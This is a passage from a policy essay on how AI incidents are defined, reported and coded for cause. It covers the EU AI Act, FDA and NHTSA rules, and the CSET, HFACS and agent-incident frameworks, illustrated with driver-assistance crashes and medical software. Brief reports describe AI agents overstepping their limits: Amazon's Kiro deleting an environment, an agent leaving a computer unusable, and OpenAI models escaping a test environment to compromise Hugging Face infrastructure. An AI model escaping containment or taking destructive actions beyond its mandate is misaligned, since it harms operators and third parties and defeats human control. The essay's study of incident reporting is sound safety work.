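The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has the broadest definition. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. Their definition of "use" includes unintentional misuse and use outside the intended purpose. A system can therefore work as designed and still be involved in an incident, for example because an engineer gave it too many permissions or a driver stopped watching it.

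An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses. The FDA's letter about stroke software cited no injured patients, so the misuse it described would be a hazard.

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is similarly broad. It collects harms and near harms from deployed AI systems, and people review each one before adding it, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann points out that one entry can cover several harmful events, and that the database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents whatever attracts their attention. Journalists are more likely to report a fatal crash in a car that was steering itself than a case where a doctor overlooks a blocked artery because the software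 gave no alert.

### Foreseeable misuse and unexpected errors in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to report, but a narrower one. Providers of high-risk AI systems must tell national authorities about any serious incident. The Act defines this as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
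- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own, so the term's meaning depends largely on how regulators interpret it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the reporting duty to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as ISO 14971 does, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could have foreseen.

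Some limit makes sense, because no company can anticipate every strange thing people do with its product. But the provider is the first to judge whether an error was unexpected, and it has an incentive to say yes, because it then avoids filing a report and avoids admitting that it expected the error and left users exposed. The exclusion can also hide cases where it was wrongly applied. If ten hospitals make the same error, the error is plainly foreseeable, but the authorities will not learn of the repetition if the provider treats each case as unexpected.

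The draft has a more basic problem with systems that work as designed, because it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. BlueCruise illustrates the difficulty, although Article 73 does not apply to cars, which the EU regulates separately. When a Ford travelling above 65 mph does not slow for a stationary vehicle, its cruise control is working as Ford designed it. The draft's four examples of indirect harm all begin with wrong or discriminatory output, such as a faulty scan analysis that misleads a doctor, and none begins with correct output that somebody misreads. The draft's list of incidents and malfunctions includes "unexpected system behaviour", which might cover a system that surprises its user, but the draft does not specify whose expectations count.

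AI systems that are medical devices are largely outside Article 73 too. Their providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under it, and would report a patient's death under the EU's medical device regulation. That regulation's definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. This covers a doctor who misreads a cluttered screen, but perhaps not one who forgets to check it.

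The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice accompanying the draft, invited comments until 7 November 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The EU has also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components. The duty to report covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

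Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

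### American rules that do not depend on fault

The FDA's rule on device reports, 21 CFR Part 803, is more explicit about users. It lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to a reportable death or serious injury, along with failure, malfunction and faults in design, manufacture or labelling. Attributing a death to a doctor's error therefore does not exempt a manufacturer from reporting it.

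NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, which dates from 2021, applies regardless of fault. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the manufacturer of a car with partial automation must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of five things happened: someone died, someone went to hospital, the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Since June 2025, the manufacturer has had five days to report after learning of the crash. In early 2024, it had one day for the most serious crashes.

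The 30-second window is useful because the driver or the car may switch the automation off just before impact. Without the window, a manufacturer could truthfully leave out a crash that the automation had led to. The drawback is that the order also covers crashes in which automation played no part, such as when another driver rear-ends a car that is steering itself.

### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

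A manufacturer can only report a crash that it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Police had attended both crashes, which killed three people in total.

Ford reported 35 crashes under the order between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of 16 from the driver or someone acting for the driver. NHTSA's records list telematics, the data a car transmits wirelessly, as the source for only two. One involved an automation system that Ford was testing, and the description of the other says the driver reported it. The source is unknown for 11 crashes, but there is no clear case in which telematics alerted Ford to a customer's crash. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had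 deployed, because Ford had not designed them to detect reportable crashes.

A scheme that relies on drivers to report incidents is poorly suited to recording drivers' errors, because some drivers die in the crash and those who were looking at a phone have little reason to call the manufacturer.

Tesla reported 2,439 crashes in the same period, about 85% of the total for all carmakers. No other carmaker reported more than 99. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics, compared with roughly a quarter for the other carmakers combined, calculated from the NTSB's percentages. Tesla learned of about 415 crashes in other ways, which is still more than four times as many as any other carmaker reported in total. Telematics therefore explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The number of cars on the road and how much people use the automation must also matter.

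The other carmakers have low numbers even though they sell many such cars. In a study of nine companies other than Tesla, which together account for 80% of American passenger vehicles, 54% of 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane and control their speed. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably does not reflect the full extent of crashes with partial automation.

A manufacturer may know about a crash but lack the data to describe it. The order covers the last 30 seconds, but Ford's BlueCruise module was designed to save only the last two seconds. In the San Antonio crash it saved nothing, and the car's continuous transmission of BlueCruise data stopped five and a half minutes before impact. The NTSB had to reconstruct the driver's behaviour from other modules. No federal rule requires carmakers to record whether partial automation was on or what warnings it gave.

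These gaps make human error especially hard to study. Investigators can estimate a car's speed from the damage, but the wreck doesn't show where the driver was looking or whether a chime sounded. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. It also wants these cars to record driver alerts, system faults and occasions when the automation would not switch on.

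### How the schemes code causes

Perset and colleagues propose an incident form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. In one mandatory field, the person filling in the form records how the AI system was related to the incident and can choose several answers. The system may have directly caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act. The other options are human error, a failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse".

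The form divides human error into errors by developers, operators and users. Its definition of operator error describes unusually well how people cause harm with working systems. It covers lack of skill, incorrect configuration, inadequate monitoring and inappropriate application, and applies even if the system worked as intended.

The form handles overreliance worse, because it puts it under the same option as intentional misuse. A driver who trusted BlueCruise too much is therefore grouped with someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. The form's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion, and its example of operator error is an operator who misinterprets a recommendation. A physician may accept a suggestion because they misinterpreted it, so different people could easily code the same event differently.

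Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, malicious misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. Hoffmann tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents.

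An incident can have more than one mechanism, so the counts add up to more than 200, and some of those 89 incidents may also involve a failure of oversight. Hoffmann uses driver-assistance crashes as examples of both mechanisms, which is reasonable because a car and its driver can miss the same obstacle. But the database contains dozens of such crashes, and a researcher who allowed only one mechanism per incident could change the totals considerably by choosing which one to assign to them.

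Press reports also leave out much of what a coder needs to classify an incident. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. A coder needs similar inside knowledge to decide whether an operator could have caught an error.

Aviation investigators have a more detailed scheme for classifying human error, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Shappell and Wiegmann published it in 2000, building on Reason's idea of latent conditions. It has four levels, and the Uber crash in Tempe had contributing factors at each one.

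| Level | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator looked at a phone instead of the road |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She was alone on a monotonous route she had driven many times |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings of operators |
| Organisational influences | Uber had removed the second person from the car |

An analyst who uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has to look for causes at all four of its levels, which makes it harder to stop at the operator's error. But the scheme suits organisations that employ and supervise the people who make the errors. An analyst can record a faulty product from another company only as a precondition for those errors.

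Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from this tradition but classify the errors of an AI agent instead of a pilot's. They divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors are the conditions in which it worked, such as an unclear request or access to more tools than the task required. Cognitive errors are the agent's faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In one of their examples, a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable.

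This makes sense for agents, because "the software failed" does not adequately explain their decisions. The disadvantage is that it treats people's errors as part of the agent's surroundings. An analyst would record that the agent had too much access, but the framework has no comparable category for why somebody granted it.

### Four cases under three schemes

The table shows how four cases could plausibly be coded under each scheme. In the stroke case, a doctor takes the lack of an alert to mean a scan is clear, but the blockage is in an artery the software does not check. In the chatbot case, a patient leaves out an important symptom and gets reassuring advice.

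| Case | CSET | HFACS | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise in San Antonio | Failure of human oversight, perhaps also AI failure | Unsafe act: driver looked away. Precondition: monitor accepted brief glances | System: cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at speed. Cognitive: emergency braking did not respond |
| Stroke triage | Failure of human oversight or integration harm | Unsafe act: doctor misjudged the scan's status. Precondition: time pressure. Supervision: nobody checked that a specialist had read it | No error by the software |
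| Amazon outage | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Unsafe act: someone set the role too broadly. Supervision: no second approval. Organisation: AI tools got engineers' permissions | Contextual: too much access. Cognitive: decision to delete the environment |
| Chatbot patient | AI failure or integration harm | Unsafe act: patient left out a symptom. Precondition: no medical training | Contextual: incomplete information. Cognitive: did not ask about other symptoms |

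The two schemes produce very different codings of the San Antonio case. The HFACS coding focuses on the driver's glances and leaves the upper two levels empty, because a private motorist has no supervisor or employer. The framework of Ezell and colleagues has the opposite emphasis and omits the glances. A reader of only the HFACS coding might recommend a campaign against distraction, while a reader of only the other coding might recommend better sensors. Neither coding captures the interaction between a driver who kept looking away and a monitor that kept allowing it.

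CSET's categories can represent both sides, but the definition of AI failure is a problem. Hoffmann describes such failures as generally unexpected by the developer, but Ford did not expect its cruise control or emergency braking to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle in those conditions. On a strict reading, an AI failure would therefore count purely as a failure of oversight if the company had predicted it.

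The stroke case looks like purely human error under any scheme that starts with the software's mistakes, because the software was not meant to check that artery. Only HFACS and the category of integration harm direct attention to the hospital, which could have made sure a specialist read every scan promptly.

The Amazon outage is the easiest to code, partly because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and set the rules. HFACS covers how the role became too broad, and the agent framework covers what Kiro did with it. Coding Kiro's decision properly would require evidence that Amazon has not published. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and make them available to investigators. They note that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

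None of the three schemes fits the patient's case well. "Failure of human oversight" implies that the patient was responsible for checking the chatbot, and "unsafe act" poorly describes not knowing which symptom mattered. The OECD form's "user error" comes closer, because it covers improper inputs and misunderstandings due to lack of training.

### One cause or several

When each event is coded with a single cause, the categories add up to 100%, trends are easy to follow, and the coder has to decide which cause mattered most. If coders can choose as many causes as they like, they may choose nearly all of them for each event, and a regulator would learn little from the database.

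Many events have several necessary causes, so recording only one cause per event requires an arbitrary rule for choosing it. Suppose that in 60 of 100 crashes, the driver was inattentive and the driver-monitoring system failed to detect it. In another 30, only the driver was at fault, and in the remaining 10, only the design was.

| Coding rule | Human error | Design fault |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, human error takes priority | 90 | 10 |
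| One cause, design takes priority | 30 | 70 |
| Both causes allowed | 90 | 70 |

A manufacturer could use the first row to argue that design is a minor problem, although a better monitor might have helped in 70 crashes. A critic could use the second row to play down the drivers' role. Only the third row leaves nothing out, even though its numbers add up to 160.

Multiple-cause coding is therefore better, provided that coders must justify each cause. They could state the evidence for it and whether the event would probably have happened without it. The NTSB does something similar in prose when it separates the probable cause from contributing factors, although readers often remember only the probable cause.

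Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft for assuming that each incident has one system and one cause. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. Their criticism of the draft's approach to causation is a little too harsh, because the draft treats an incident as causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, and several things can pass that test. But they are right that a provider that reports only on its own system may miss an interaction. Raytheon and STN Atlas, for example, could each have reported that its own equipment on the Royal Majesty worked as designed.

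### The incentive to blame the user

A company's incentive to call an event user error depends on what triggers a report. Blaming the user does not remove the duty to report a death under the FDA's rule or NHTSA's order, but calling an error "unexpected" can remove it under the Commission's draft. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to use the label under the Commission's draft, where doing so also leaves the least evidence.

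People who describe incidents are biased in different directions. An engineer who approved a destructive command may prefer to blame the agent, and so may a lawyer whose client is suing its developer. Journalists may find a story about a rogue AI more interesting than one about a permission setting. Letting the public file reports, as the OECD plans to do with its AI Incidents Monitor, would add accounts that companies leave out, but it would not make the labels neutral.

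A better safeguard is to separate facts from judgement. A manufacturer can report which alerts sounded, what the screen showed and what the permissions allowed, and someone without a stake in the result can then code the cause. The OECD form helps a little because people who submit a report must state their relation to the incident, so a reader can treat "user error" with more caution when the developer chose that label.

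### Whether these events should count as AI incidents

Some people will object that including human error inflates the number of AI incidents. Drivers hit stationary vehicles long before cars could steer themselves, and engineers deleted production systems without AI. If schemes count every harmful event in which an AI system was present, the total will rise as AI spreads, even if AI doesn't make anything more dangerous. Journalists and politicians may then cite the total as evidence that AI is getting out of control.

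NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot suggests that raw crash counts can overstate the problem. The agency set aside just over half of the crashes it reviewed, so the raw count was about twice the number that remained.

However, NHTSA could sort the crashes only because it had collected them all. If it had excluded driver error from the start, it would have lost most of the frontal collisions that revealed how poorly Tesla checked drivers' attention. Similarly, the San Antonio crash would have added nothing new as an ordinary case of distracted driving, but treating it as an event involving BlueCruise revealed that the monitor in every car with the same software accepted glances of 0.2 seconds.

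How broad a scheme should be depends partly on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among the seven dimensions of such a system. A scheme for learning from mistakes should cover errors of use and near misses. One that leads directly to fines should be narrower, because it would otherwise penalize companies for accidents they could not have prevented.

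A scheme meant for learning can sensibly count an error as an AI incident if the AI system's design, output or presence made the error more likely or its consequences worse. An engineer who approves a database deletion after a hundred harmless requests from an agent has probably caused an AI incident, because the earlier requests encouraged the habit of approving. It would not be an AI incident if the engineer deleted the database by hand while an AI assistant happened to be open in another window.

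The patient's case is harder because the control group in the Oxford study suggests that many patients who decide badly after asking a chatbot would have decided badly anyway, and no one can tell from a single record which ones. The record can still show that the chatbot never asked about a symptom, which its developer could fix. To find out whether chatbots make patients' decisions worse, researchers need to compare patients who used one with people who did not, and no incident database includes the second group.
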